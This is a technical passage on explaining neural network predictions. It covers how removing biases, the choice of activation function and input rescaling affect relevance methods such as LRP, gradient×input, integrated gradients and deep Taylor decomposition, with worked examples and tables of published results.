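Conservation follows from homogeneity in two lines. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write $f(tx) = t f(x)$ and differentiate both sides with respect to $t$. By the chain rule,

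$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{tx} = f(x).$$

Setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, so the gradient×input scores add up to the output. The theorem requires the gradient to exist at $x$, which it does unless some neuron is exactly at its threshold.

Even in a network with biases, the left side at $t = 1$ is the rate at which the output grows as one scales up the whole input, so gradient×input always adds up to that rate. The rate is certain to equal the output only in a homogeneous network.

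In the running example, doubling the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$ raises A from 1 to 2 and B from 3 to 6, so the output doubles from 4 to 8. With a bias of −0.5 on neuron A, the output rises from 3.5 to 7.5 instead of doubling to 7. For an input of $(2t, t)$, the output is $4t - 0.5$ as long as A is active. The slope of 4 equals the sum of the gradient×input scores at $(2, 1)$.

The relative error shrinks as the input grows. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* uses the 2019 paper's observation that scaling the input by $c$ has the same effect as dividing all biases by $c$ and multiplying the output by $c$. In the example, halving the bias to −0.25 gives an output of 3.75 at $(2, 1)$, and doubling that gives 7.5, the output at $(4, 2)$ with the original bias. Networks with small biases are therefore almost homogeneous, except for inputs close to zero.

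### Integrated gradients in a single step

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{tx} \, dt.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(0)$ even if the network has biases, but approximating the integral usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

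Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients can be computed from a single gradient if the network is positively homogeneous. The gradient is the same at $tx$ as at $x$ for every positive $t$, so averaging it over $t$ gives the gradient at $x$, and integrated gradients reduces to gradient×input.

With the bias of −0.5, the two methods disagree. Neuron A switches on halfway along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, which changes the gradient from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$. The average gradient is therefore $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the relevances are $(3, 0.5)$, which add up to 3.5. Gradient×input gives $(4, 0)$ instead. Without the bias, A is active from the start and both methods give $(4, 0)$.

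Hesse and colleagues compared gradient×input scores with integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs. In three ordinary networks, the two differed by 79% to 98% on average, relative to the size of the integrated gradients. In the same architectures without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, which came from approximating the integral.

Removing biases reduced the computation needed for these scores, but there is little sign that it made them better. Hesse and colleagues masked pixels in order of relevance and recorded the effect on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Integrated gradients on the ordinary AlexNet did better on all four measures than gradient×input on AlexNet without biases, though scores from two different networks are not strictly comparable.

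### Conservation for pairs of inputs

Eberle and colleagues use zero biases to extend conservation to the similarity between two inputs $x$ and $x'$. A network turns each input into a list of features, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching features. Their method, BiLRP, assigns relevance to pairs of parts, one from $x$ and one from $x'$. It could show, for example, that two photographs count as similar because both contain a wheel.

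BiLRP passes relevance from pairs of neurons $(j, j')$ to pairs $(i, i')$ in the layer below:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{jj'} \frac{x_i\, \rho(w_{ij})}{\sum_{k} x_{k}\, \rho(w_{kj})} \cdot \frac{x'_{i'}\, \rho(w_{i'j'})}{\sum_{k'} x'_{k'}\, \rho(w_{k'j'})}\, R_{jj'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+.$$

This is the γ-rule applied once for each input. To prove conservation, Eberle and colleagues sum the left side over all pairs $(i, i')$. Each fraction then sums to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, as in ordinary LRP, and the pair relevances add up to the similarity. Zero biases ensure that the denominators are positive whenever both neurons are active, and that no bias receives part of the relevance.

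If biases receive a share of the relevance, the errors for the two inputs multiply. For example, a network with feature neurons A and B might compare the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Without biases, the features are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the similarity and the sum of the pair relevances are both 4. With a bias of −0.5, A outputs 0.5 for both inputs and contributes 0.25 to the similarity. LRP-0 with the bias as an extra neuron gives A's inputs twice A's relevance on each side of the comparison, so their pairs get a total of 1, or four times A's contribution.

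Eberle and colleagues also applied BiLRP to features from VGG-16. The standard version of that network has biases, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly.

### What happens to accuracy

Hesse and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and a variant of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with and without biases. The ResNet variant omits batch normalization, which would have reintroduced constant terms. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison on four datasets and averaged the results over three training runs.

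Later work often removes biases as part of a larger redesign. B-cos networks replace each weighted sum with one that also shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. Without biases, their output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) sets the biases of its convolutional networks to zero for this reason. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted ordinary trained networks into B-cos networks by further training, and tested how much removing the biases contributed on ResNet-18.

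| Network and data | With biases | Without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet (top 5) | 79.21% | 78.54% | Hesse and colleagues |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (top 5) | 90.44% | 90.25% | Hesse and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 variant, ImageNet (top 5) | 92.56% | 91.12% | Hesse and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.37% | 73.82% | Geng and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.62% | 67.33% | Geng and colleagues |
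| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 89.10% | 89.02% | Geng and colleagues |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 88.12% | 88.27% | Geng and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 after conversion, ImageNet | 71.2% | 71.5% | Arya and colleagues |

"Top 5" counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Most of the differences are well under one percentage point. The exception is ResNet-50, which lost about 1.5 points in both studies. Hesse and colleagues call their losses marginal, but ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.4% to 8.9%, about a fifth more mistakes. Arya and colleagues write that networks without biases can perform significantly worse.

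In their own test on ResNet-18, removing the biases did not reduce accuracy and improved the explanations. They arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the relevance fell on the right picture. This share was 47% for the converted network with biases and 88% without. After the full conversion, five of twelve networks were more accurate than the originals, but the strongest, a ResNet-50 with an improved training recipe, fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. The conversion also changed the weighted sums, so the missing biases may not have caused that loss.

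The approach has since spread beyond images. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts trained language models in a similar way. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) build networks for graphs, such as molecules, that give exact decompositions, and they report small losses in accuracy. Many large language models already have no biases in most of their layers. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama and Gemma omit them, and earlier work found that this makes training more stable. But these models contain other operations that aren't homogeneous, so Euler's theorem doesn't apply to them as a whole.

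The cost of merely keeping biases non-positive is harder to state, because the experiment on pairs of digits had no unconstrained network for comparison.

### What a network without biases cannot compute

A homogeneous network must output zero when its input is zero, so all classes get the same score and softmax gives them equal probabilities. Geng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because ordinary classifiers often strongly favor certain classes when shown a black image. However, equal probabilities are a disadvantage if the right answer to an empty input is "nothing here".

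A network without biases also can't represent a fixed threshold. The neuron $\max(0, x - 2)$ outputs 0 at $x = 1$ and 2 at $x = 4$, but a homogeneous function that is 0 at 1 must also be 0 at 4. With several inputs, the predicted class can't change along a straight line leading away from the origin, so no such network can separate the points inside a circle around the origin from those outside, however many layers it has. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) trained networks on what they call the circle dataset, and both deep and shallow networks without biases failed.

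A network with only one hidden layer is restricted further. Zhang and colleagues split the ReLU into two parts, $\max(0, z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z + \tfrac{1}{2} |z|$. A network that adds up such neurons without biases computes a linear function plus a function that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If the output must change sign whenever the input does, the second function must be zero and the network can compute only a linear function, though deeper networks do not have this limit.

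The loss of thresholds may even help with photographs, because scaling the input changes an image's contrast but rarely what the image shows. When Geng and colleagues multiplied their test images by 0.25, the accuracy of the network with biases fell from 89% to 67% on Fashion-MNIST and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet, while the networks without biases were unaffected. This insensitivity to scale would be a defect for a thermometer reading or a blood test, where the absolute value matters.

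B-cos networks partly avoid the problem by taking both $r$ and $1 - r$ as inputs for each color value $r$. The two always add up to 1, so the network has a constant input, and a black pixel is no longer zero in every channel.

Keeping biases non-positive rules out much less. Thresholds such as $\max(0, x - 2)$ are still available, and so is the circle. A positive bias can also be rewritten using $\max(0, z) = z + \max(0, -z)$. For neuron A with a bias of +0.5, this gives

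$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 0.5) = (x_1 - x_2) + 0.5 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1 - 0.5).$$

The last term is a neuron with a negative bias. Two neurons without biases can supply $x_1 - x_2$, and the constant moves into the next layer, where we can repeat the step if it makes a bias positive. Eventually only a constant at the output remains, equal to the network's output at zero input. The sign constraint on hidden neurons therefore requires at most three times as many neurons, provided the output neuron may have a bias of either sign. Training may not find such a network, however.

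### Explaining one network by means of another

If people will use the constrained network itself, its explanations describe the right model, and the only question is whether the network is accurate enough. Hesse and colleagues advise checking this for each application before removing the biases.

If someone trains a constrained copy of an unconstrained network already in use just to explain it, similar accuracy doesn't show that the two networks compute their answers in the same way. The two Fashion-MNIST networks were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy on normal images but 22 points apart at a quarter of the contrast, so they must have computed different functions. Even two networks that agree on every image at normal contrast can have different gradient×input scores, because these scores add up to the rate at which the output changes with contrast.

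In Grabska-Barwińska's comparison, removing the biases changed the relevances far more in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16, so the architecture seems to affect how well a copy without biases represents the original. Further training, as in the B-cos conversions, also changes the weights, so a converted network's heatmaps could be clearer either because they show the same computation better or because the network has learned to rely on different parts of the image.

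## How does the choice of activation function affect the method?

Removing a network's biases makes it homogeneous only if its activation functions add no constant of their own. ReLU adds none, and the derivations so far have relied on this and on two more of its properties:

- ReLU outputs zero at a pre-activation of zero. A network without biases therefore outputs zero when its input is zero.
- ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the z⁺-rule's shares in the next layer cannot be negative either.
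- An active ReLU neuron outputs exactly its pre-activation. Its Taylor expansion has no residual, and LRP-0 equals gradient×input.

The table compares ReLU with seven other activation functions. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The lower limits for GELU and SiLU come from *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025).

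| Activation | $g(z)$ | Output at $z = 0$ | Lower limit of output | Linear for $z > 0$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | $z$ if $z > 0$, otherwise $0.01z$ | 0 | none | yes |
| ELU | $z$ if $z > 0$, otherwise $e^z - 1$ | 0 | −1 | yes |
| tanh | $\tanh(z)$ | 0 | −1 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1 / (1 + e^{-z})$ | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Softplus | $\ln(1 + e^z)$ | 0.693 | 0 | nearly, for large $z$ |
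| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | 0 | −0.170 | nearly, for large $z$ |
| SiLU (Swish) | $z / (1 + e^{-z})$ | 0 | −0.278 | nearly, for large $z$ |

Only ReLU has all three properties. Leaky ReLU comes closest, since it is linear on both sides of zero and lacks only non-negative outputs.

### A bias that is not among the parameters

At a pre-activation of zero, a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 and a softplus neuron outputs ln 2, or about 0.693. A ReLU neuron would need a positive bias to do the same. The constant then reaches every neuron $k$ in the next layer, whose weighted inputs one can split into two parts:

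$$\sum_j x_j w_{jk} = \sum_j \big(x_j - g(0)\big) w_{jk} + g(0) \sum_j w_{jk}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network's input, so it acts as an additional bias for neuron $k$, with the same sign as the sum of the weights. For example, the two-neuron network's output weights are both 1, so with softplus instead of ReLU it outputs 1.386 at the origin, even though all its biases are zero.

Deep Taylor decomposition can't find a root for a neuron with a sigmoid or softplus activation, because both functions are positive at every pre-activation. Their outputs fall to 0.01 only at a pre-activation of about −4.6. The condition $b_j \leq 0$ doesn't help, since it guarantees a root only if the activation function is zero at some pre-activation that the search can reach.

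A strongly negative bias can at least make a sigmoid's output at zero input small. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) used this in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* to design LSTM cells that would be easier to explain. They applied a sigmoid to the values that a cell adds to its memory, so that positive and negative contributions could not cancel. A sigmoid's output is always positive, which makes the memory drift upward, so they reduced the drift with a negative bias, typically between −1 and −5. With a bias of −5 and no input, the sigmoid outputs 0.007 instead of 0.5. They chose a scaled tanh to read the memory because it outputs zero at zero, so an empty memory passes nothing on.

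### Output divided by input

The rules of LRP don't contain the derivative of the activation function. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) states them for a general activation function $g$ and notes that LRP does not use gradients. However, Ancona and colleagues' shortcut for the ε-rule is a modified gradient computation that replaces each derivative $g'(z_j)$ with $g(z_j)/z_j$.

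Their proof that it gives the right relevances goes down the network in the same way as the proof for ReLU. Let $D_j$ be the modified derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$, and suppose that $R_j = x_j D_j$ for every neuron in some layer. Since $x_j = g(z_j)$, the LRP-0 message from neuron $j$ to input $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = x_i \cdot w_{ij} \cdot \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j} \cdot D_j.$$

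Adding up the messages gives $x_i$ times the sum from the chain rule, with the ratio in place of the activation function's derivative. This holds for any activation function. It also holds with biases, as long as each bias keeps its own share of the relevance and ε is negligible.

Many later papers express the same idea as the identity rule. They treat a neuron as two steps, a weighted sum and an activation function. The activation function has one input and one output, so if it is to conserve relevance, all of the output's relevance must go to the pre-activation. *MambaLRP* (2024) states this rule explicitly for SiLU. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that one can implement it by writing the activation as

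$$z_j \cdot \left[\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\right]$$

and telling the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The network's output stays the same, and ordinary gradient×input on the rewritten network gives the LRP relevances. If $z_j$ is exactly zero, they set the output to zero, which is correct for GELU and SiLU but would be wrong for a sigmoid.

If the ratio $g(z)/z$ equals the derivative $g'(z)$ at every nonzero $z$, then the ratio's own derivative, $(z g'(z) - g(z))/z^2$, is zero, so the ratio is constant on each side of zero. The function must then consist of two straight lines that meet at the origin. ReLU and leaky ReLU have this form, so LRP-0 equals gradient×input for both. The table gives the ratio and the derivative for all eight functions at three pre-activations.

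| Activation | $z = -1$: ratio, derivative | $z = 0.01$: ratio, derivative | $z = 3$: ratio, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| ELU | 0.632, 0.368 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| tanh | 0.762, 0.420 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.332, 0.010 |
| Sigmoid | −0.269, 0.197 | 50.2, 0.250 | 0.318, 0.045 |
| Softplus | −0.313, 0.269 | 69.8, 0.502 | 1.016, 0.953 |
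| GELU | 0.159, −0.083 | 0.504, 0.508 | 0.999, 1.012 |
| SiLU | 0.269, 0.072 | 0.502, 0.505 | 0.953, 1.088 |

To explain a neuron's output $f(z)$, LRP-0 multiplies each input's contribution by $f(z)/z$, while gradient×input multiplies it by the slope at $z$. If the activation function is zero at zero, $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. The two methods therefore give very different results for tanh at $z = 3$, where the curve is almost flat after rising steeply near zero. For example, a tanh neuron with contributions of 4 and −1 outputs 0.995. LRP-0 gives its inputs 1.33 and −0.33, while gradient×input gives them 0.04 and −0.01, which account for very little of the output.

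A Taylor expansion at the root $z = 0$ overestimates the output instead. The slope of tanh there is 1, so for $z = 3$ the first-order term is 3, about three times the actual output. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this mismatch for LSTMs and note that it disappears if tanh is replaced with ReLU or removed.

### DeepLIFT and the failure near zero

DeepLIFT also amounts to a modified gradient. Ancona and colleagues show that its basic rule replaces each derivative with

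$$\frac{g(z_j) - g(\bar{z}_j)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j},$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation for the reference input. If the reference input is zero, the network has no biases and $g(0) = 0$, every $\bar{z}_j$ is zero and the expression reduces to $g(z_j)/z_j$. Under these conditions, DeepLIFT and the ε-rule give the same scores. They name ReLU and tanh as examples, and ELU, GELU and SiLU also qualify.

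Sigmoid and softplus don't qualify. Their ratio of output to pre-activation grows without bound as $z_j$ approaches zero, and it changes sign there because the output stays positive when the pre-activation turns negative. In the two-neuron network with softplus, neuron A has a pre-activation of 0.01 at $(1.01, 1)$ and −0.01 at $(1, 1.01)$, so a small change in the input moves the ratio from a large positive value to a large negative one.

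| Input | Output | LRP-0 | Gradient×input | DeepLIFT, reference $(0, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.01, 1)$ | 2.83 | (71.6, −68.8) | (1.40, 0.38) | (1.23, 0.22) |
| $(1, 1.01)$ | 2.82 | (−67.8, 70.6) | (1.38, 0.39) | (1.22, 0.22) |

A tiny change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged but reverses the LRP-0 scores. These scores add up to the output in both rows, so a conservation check would not reveal the problem. DeepLIFT's scores stay stable because they exclude the 1.386 that the network outputs at the origin. LRP could achieve the same effect by letting the constant $g(0)$ keep a share of the relevance, as a bias does.

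Unlike a ReLU neuron's relevance, a softplus neuron's relevance generally does not shrink with $z_j$, because the neuron still outputs about 0.69 when its pre-activation is zero. Only ε limits the ratio, and with ε = 0.001 the limit for softplus is still 693.

Ancona and colleagues observed the failure in trained networks. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST with each of ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. To test the explanations, they set random groups of pixels to zero and compared the change in the class score with the sum of those pixels' relevances. With sigmoid and softplus, the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful scores, and its heatmaps concentrated the relevance on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspected that the large ratios near zero caused this. Poor training can't explain it, since accuracy was between 97.9% and 98.1% for the fully connected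 networks and between 98.6% and 99.1% for the convolutional ones.

The results for tanh were more mixed. In the fully connected network, gradient×input predicted the effect of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did, so the flat parts of the tanh curve are evidently not always a problem for gradient×input.

Sigmoids cause difficulty in hidden layers, but not at the end of a classifier if the explanation starts from the logit, before the sigmoid. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, note that hidden-layer sigmoids are less common in feedforward and convolutional layers but still used in recurrent networks. They consider LRP-0 mathematically unusable there if it is implemented with the ratio.

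### Opposite signs with GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU avoid the divergence because they are products of the pre-activation and a gate. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU in this form, with a gate that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. The gate is exactly the ratio $g(z)/z$. For SiLU it is the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$, and the derivative has a second term:

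$$g'(z) = \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big).$$

The identity rule keeps $\sigma(z)$ and drops the second term, which describes how the gate changes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also doesn't differentiate the gate in its backward pass, but it uses $\sigma(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the identity rule's ratio.

For negative $z$, the second term of the derivative is negative and can be larger in magnitude than the gate. GELU has its minimum at $z = -0.752$ and SiLU at $z = -1.278$. Below these points, each function falls as $z$ rises, so its derivative is negative while the ratio of output to input is still positive. At $z = -1$, GELU has a ratio of 0.159 and a derivative of −0.083.

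A GELU neuron whose two inputs contribute 1 and −2 has an output of −0.159. LRP-0 assigns the inputs 0.159 and −0.317, which add up to the output. Gradient×input assigns them −0.083 and 0.167, so both signs are reversed and the sum is 0.083.

Removing each input in turn shows that each method gets one sign right. Without the contribution of 1, the pre-activation is −2 and the output rises to −0.046, so this input had lowered the output, as gradient×input indicates. Without the contribution of −2, the output rises to 0.841, so this input had also lowered it, as LRP-0 indicates. Since both inputs lowered the output but their contributions have opposite signs, no method that multiplies both contributions by the same number could get both signs right.

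The outputs in this range are small, so a single neuron rarely has much effect. But a layer may have thousands of such neurons, and their effects can add up.

### What negative activations do to the z⁺-rule

The z⁺-rule assumes that inputs are never negative, but with tanh they often are. Suppose a neuron's inputs are 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5, with weights 1, 1 and −1. The contributions are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.5, and the pre-activation is 0.4. The z⁺-rule drops the third input because its weight is negative, although it contributed the most. The denominator is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the shares are −4, 5 and 0. The shares add up to one, but the first input, which raised the pre-activation, gets a negative share, and the second, which lowered it, gets a large positive share.

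The usual remedy is to select by the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the weight. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) does this because GELU can output negative values, and keeps only the input-weight pairs whose product is at least zero. This is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, without a bias. In the example, it gives shares of 0.44, 0 and 0.56. Arras, Puri and colleagues add the bias to the rule's denominator when it is positive.

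This restores positivity, because no share is below zero and the output score at the top is positive. However, relevance may not be conserved. A neuron without positive contributions or a positive bias has a denominator of zero, and Arras, Puri and colleagues have it pass on no relevance. This is harmless with ReLU, since such a neuron outputs zero and has no relevance. But a GELU neuron with contributions of −0.3 and −0.7 outputs −0.159, and any relevance it has received is lost.

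The modified rule can also credit the wrong input. Suppose the GELU neuron with contributions of 1 and −2 feeds into an output through a weight of −1. It adds 0.159 to that output, and the rule assigns all of this to the input that contributed 1. Yet the neuron's output is negative only because of the other input. Setting the contribution of 1 to zero would lower the output by 0.11, while setting the contribution of −2 to zero would lower it by 1.0. A rule that counts only positive contributions assumes that a neuron matters because something activated it, which is true of ReLU but not of functions with negative outputs.

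### Higher derivatives in the Taylor expansion

In deep Taylor decomposition, ReLU creates linear regions that confine the root. Smooth activation functions do not, so Sixt and Landgraf considered softplus. They found that one could then place the root anywhere, but that a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms. The recursion creates a further problem.

Each step of the recursion computes relevances from the slope of the relevance function in the layer above, and that function already contains a slope. A case with one variable is enough to show the effect. Suppose one layer's relevance is $r(x) = g'(\tilde{x})(x - \tilde{x})$, and the rule puts the reference point halfway between zero and the input, at $\tilde{x} = x/2$. The layer below needs the derivative of this relevance:

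$$r'(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g'\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\, x\, g''\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right).$$

For an active ReLU neuron, the slope is constant, so $g''$ is zero and the last term disappears. For softplus at $x = 2$, the two terms are 0.366 and 0.098, so the second-derivative term is about a fifth of the total. The next layer down would bring in the third derivative. Sixt and Landgraf prove that a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$, and write that it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave.

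The extra terms vanish if the reference point stays fixed when the input changes, because the slope at a fixed point is constant. But the rules of deep Taylor decomposition use a reference point, called the root, that changes with the input. LRP software does not compute these derivatives, since the relevance model treats the factor $c_j$ in $R_j = x_j c_j$ as a constant. The software can therefore compute relevances for a softplus or GELU network, but the Taylor argument for the rules then requires an additional approximation that ReLU networks do not need.

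### Comparisons across activation functions

*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) gives an early comparison on a larger network. Its method, sharing ratio decomposition, treats all the channels at one image position as a single vector. It divides a position's relevance among the positions in the layer below according to how much each contributed to that vector, measured along the vector's direction. The calculation uses the values before the activation function, so it works for any activation function and includes neurons that ReLU would have switched off.

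One study trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with six activation functions. Its fidelity measure sets 200 random pixels to zero and correlates the resulting drop in the class score with the sum of those pixels' relevances. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| | ReLU | ELU | Leaky ReLU | SiLU | GELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 78.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
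| Sharing ratio decomposition | 0.078 | 0.214 | 0.065 | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| FullGrad | 0.038 | 0.209 | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| Gradient×input | −0.010 | −0.007 | −0.005 | −0.024 | −0.004 | −0.006 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.039 | – | – | – | – | – |

Han and colleagues' method scored highest with every activation function tested, though FullGrad was close behind with ELU and tanh. They evaluated the z⁺-rule only with ReLU, and wrote that most existing methods either work only with ReLU or must be redesigned for other functions. They did not try the modified rule for negative activations.

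The experiment provides little evidence about how LRP depends on the activation function. Gradient×input, which amounts to LRP-0 in the ReLU network, scored about zero in that network, so a score near zero with GELU can't be attributed to GELU. All the correlations are also low, and the networks differ in accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández later compared explanation methods on small networks with ReLU, SiLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, using data on bank loans, handwritten digits and photographs. They scored each method by comparing a network's performance after removing the least relevant features with its performance after removing all the others, and combined the results over all possible cutoffs. Integrated gradients performed best overall across their benchmarks, which also included film reviews and a larger pretrained image classifier. It never divides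 by a pre-activation, so it avoids the divergence that affects LRP-0 with sigmoids. But the networks for loans and digits had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, so it remains unclear how much the choice of activation function matters over many layers.

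## Does the explanation change when the same function is written differently?

A relevance rule uses a network's weights, biases and activations, but many different sets of these values produce the same outputs. An engineer can rescale the data, merge two layers or move a constant from one layer to another without changing any prediction. Some of these changes alter the relevances. Some also change the sign of a bias, which determines whether the network meets deep Taylor decomposition's condition on biases.

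### Moving the zero of the input scale

Image files usually store a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. Before training, some people rescale the pixels to run from 0 to 1, some from −1 to 1, and some subtract the average. Each choice puts zero in a different place. If someone adds a constant $m_i$ to each input $x_i$, the outputs stay the same as long as the first-layer biases change to

$$b_j' = b_j - \sum_i w_{ij} m_i,$$

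because the two changes cancel in every pre-activation.

In the two-neuron network, adding 1 to both inputs turns $(2, 1)$ into $(3, 2)$. To keep the neurons' outputs at 1 and 3, neuron B, whose weights are both 1, needs a bias of −2. Neuron A's weights are 1 and −1, so the shifts cancel and its bias stays at zero. Subtracting 1 from both inputs instead gives B a bias of +2. The table shows the relevances of the inputs when LRP-0 assigns the bias its own share of the relevance and the z⁺-rule includes $\max(0, b_j)$ in its denominator.

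| Input | B's bias | LRP-0 | z⁺-rule | zᴮ-rule, limits moved too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | +2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| $(2, 1)$ | 0 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| $(3, 2)$ | −2 | (6, 0) | (2.8, 1.2) | (2.4, 1.6) |

LRP-0 multiplies the input by the gradient, which is $(2, 0)$ in all three rows, so shifting the input changes the scores. The zᴮ-rule uses only a pixel's distances from its limits, which don't change if the limits move with the pixels. Here the limits move from −1 and 3 to either −2 and 2 or 0 and 4. The zᴮ-rule's scores stay the same only if the denominator leaves out the bias. If we added $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator, as Montavon and colleagues did for large classifiers, the rule would give $(1.89, 1.26)$ in the first row.

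The condition $b_j \leq 0$ holds in two of the rows and fails in the other, although the neurons do the same thing in all three. A shift doesn't change whether the exact condition for a root on the zᴮ-rule's segment holds, because that condition compares the bias with a number computed from the weights and the pixel limits, and the shift moves both by the same amount. For B, the bias is originally 0 and the maximum is 2. After subtracting 1, the bias is 2 and the maximum is 4.

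Shifting the input can make any single first-layer bias negative, but not always all of them at once. If two neurons have opposite weights, any shift that lowers one bias raises the other. Biases above the first layer can't be changed this way, because the zero point of a ReLU neuron's output is fixed.

### Checkerboards and a cat

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests such shifts on handwritten digits. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%, and the input pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps before and after, but the heatmaps from gradient×input and the z-rule changed. The white strokes of the digit are zero on the new scale, so gradient×input gives them no relevance and can only mark the black background.

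Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the difference between a digit and a black image stays the same. The researchers then added a faint checkerboard, which was the same for every image but varied from pixel to pixel. The checkerboard appeared even in the heatmaps made with the black baseline, because that baseline had the same dark value everywhere and so lacked the pattern. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would have cancelled it.

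For the last experiment they worked out a shift that produces whatever explanation one likes. The shift doesn't change the gradient, so to give pixel $i$ a gradient×input score of $s_i$ for a chosen image, one adds

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f / \partial x_i} - x_i.$$

In the two-neuron network at $(2, 1)$, giving $x_1$ a target attribution of 10 requires a shift of $m_1 = 10/2 - 2 = 3$. When the target was a hand-drawn cat and the shift was limited to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, the heatmaps for gradient×input, the z-rule and integrated gradients with either baseline showed a cat. PatternAttribution is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that takes its root from the covariance between the inputs and a neuron's output. Its heatmap did not show the cat, because adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change that covariance.

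Unlike adding a cat image to the training data, moving pixels from one standard range to another is routine, and a constant shift of −1 was enough to change the heatmaps. However, the experiments tested only one LRP rule, the z-rule. The activations above the input are the same before and after the shift, so under any rule the relevances of the first hidden layer are the same too. Only the last step of the backward pass can go wrong, and a suitable rule for that step fixes it. Suitable rules include the zᴮ-rule with its limits shifted to match the inputs, the w²-rule, which uses only the weights, and a rule that gives every input of a neuron the same share.

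### A bias as a weight on a constant input

A network can also be rewritten without biases by making each bias the weight of a constant input $x_0 = 1$, as in the proof of the full-gradient decomposition. For deeper layers, a chain of neurons can carry the 1 upward. The enlarged network meets the condition $b_j \leq 0$ whatever the signs of the original biases, because its biases are all zero.

This hardly solves the problem that the condition was meant to prevent. As with $\max(0, b_j)$ in the denominator, the z⁺-rule's search can now reach a root by lowering the bias, but doing so changes $x_0$, which is 1 for every real input. The difficulty is now whether the root is a possible input, rather than the sign of the bias.

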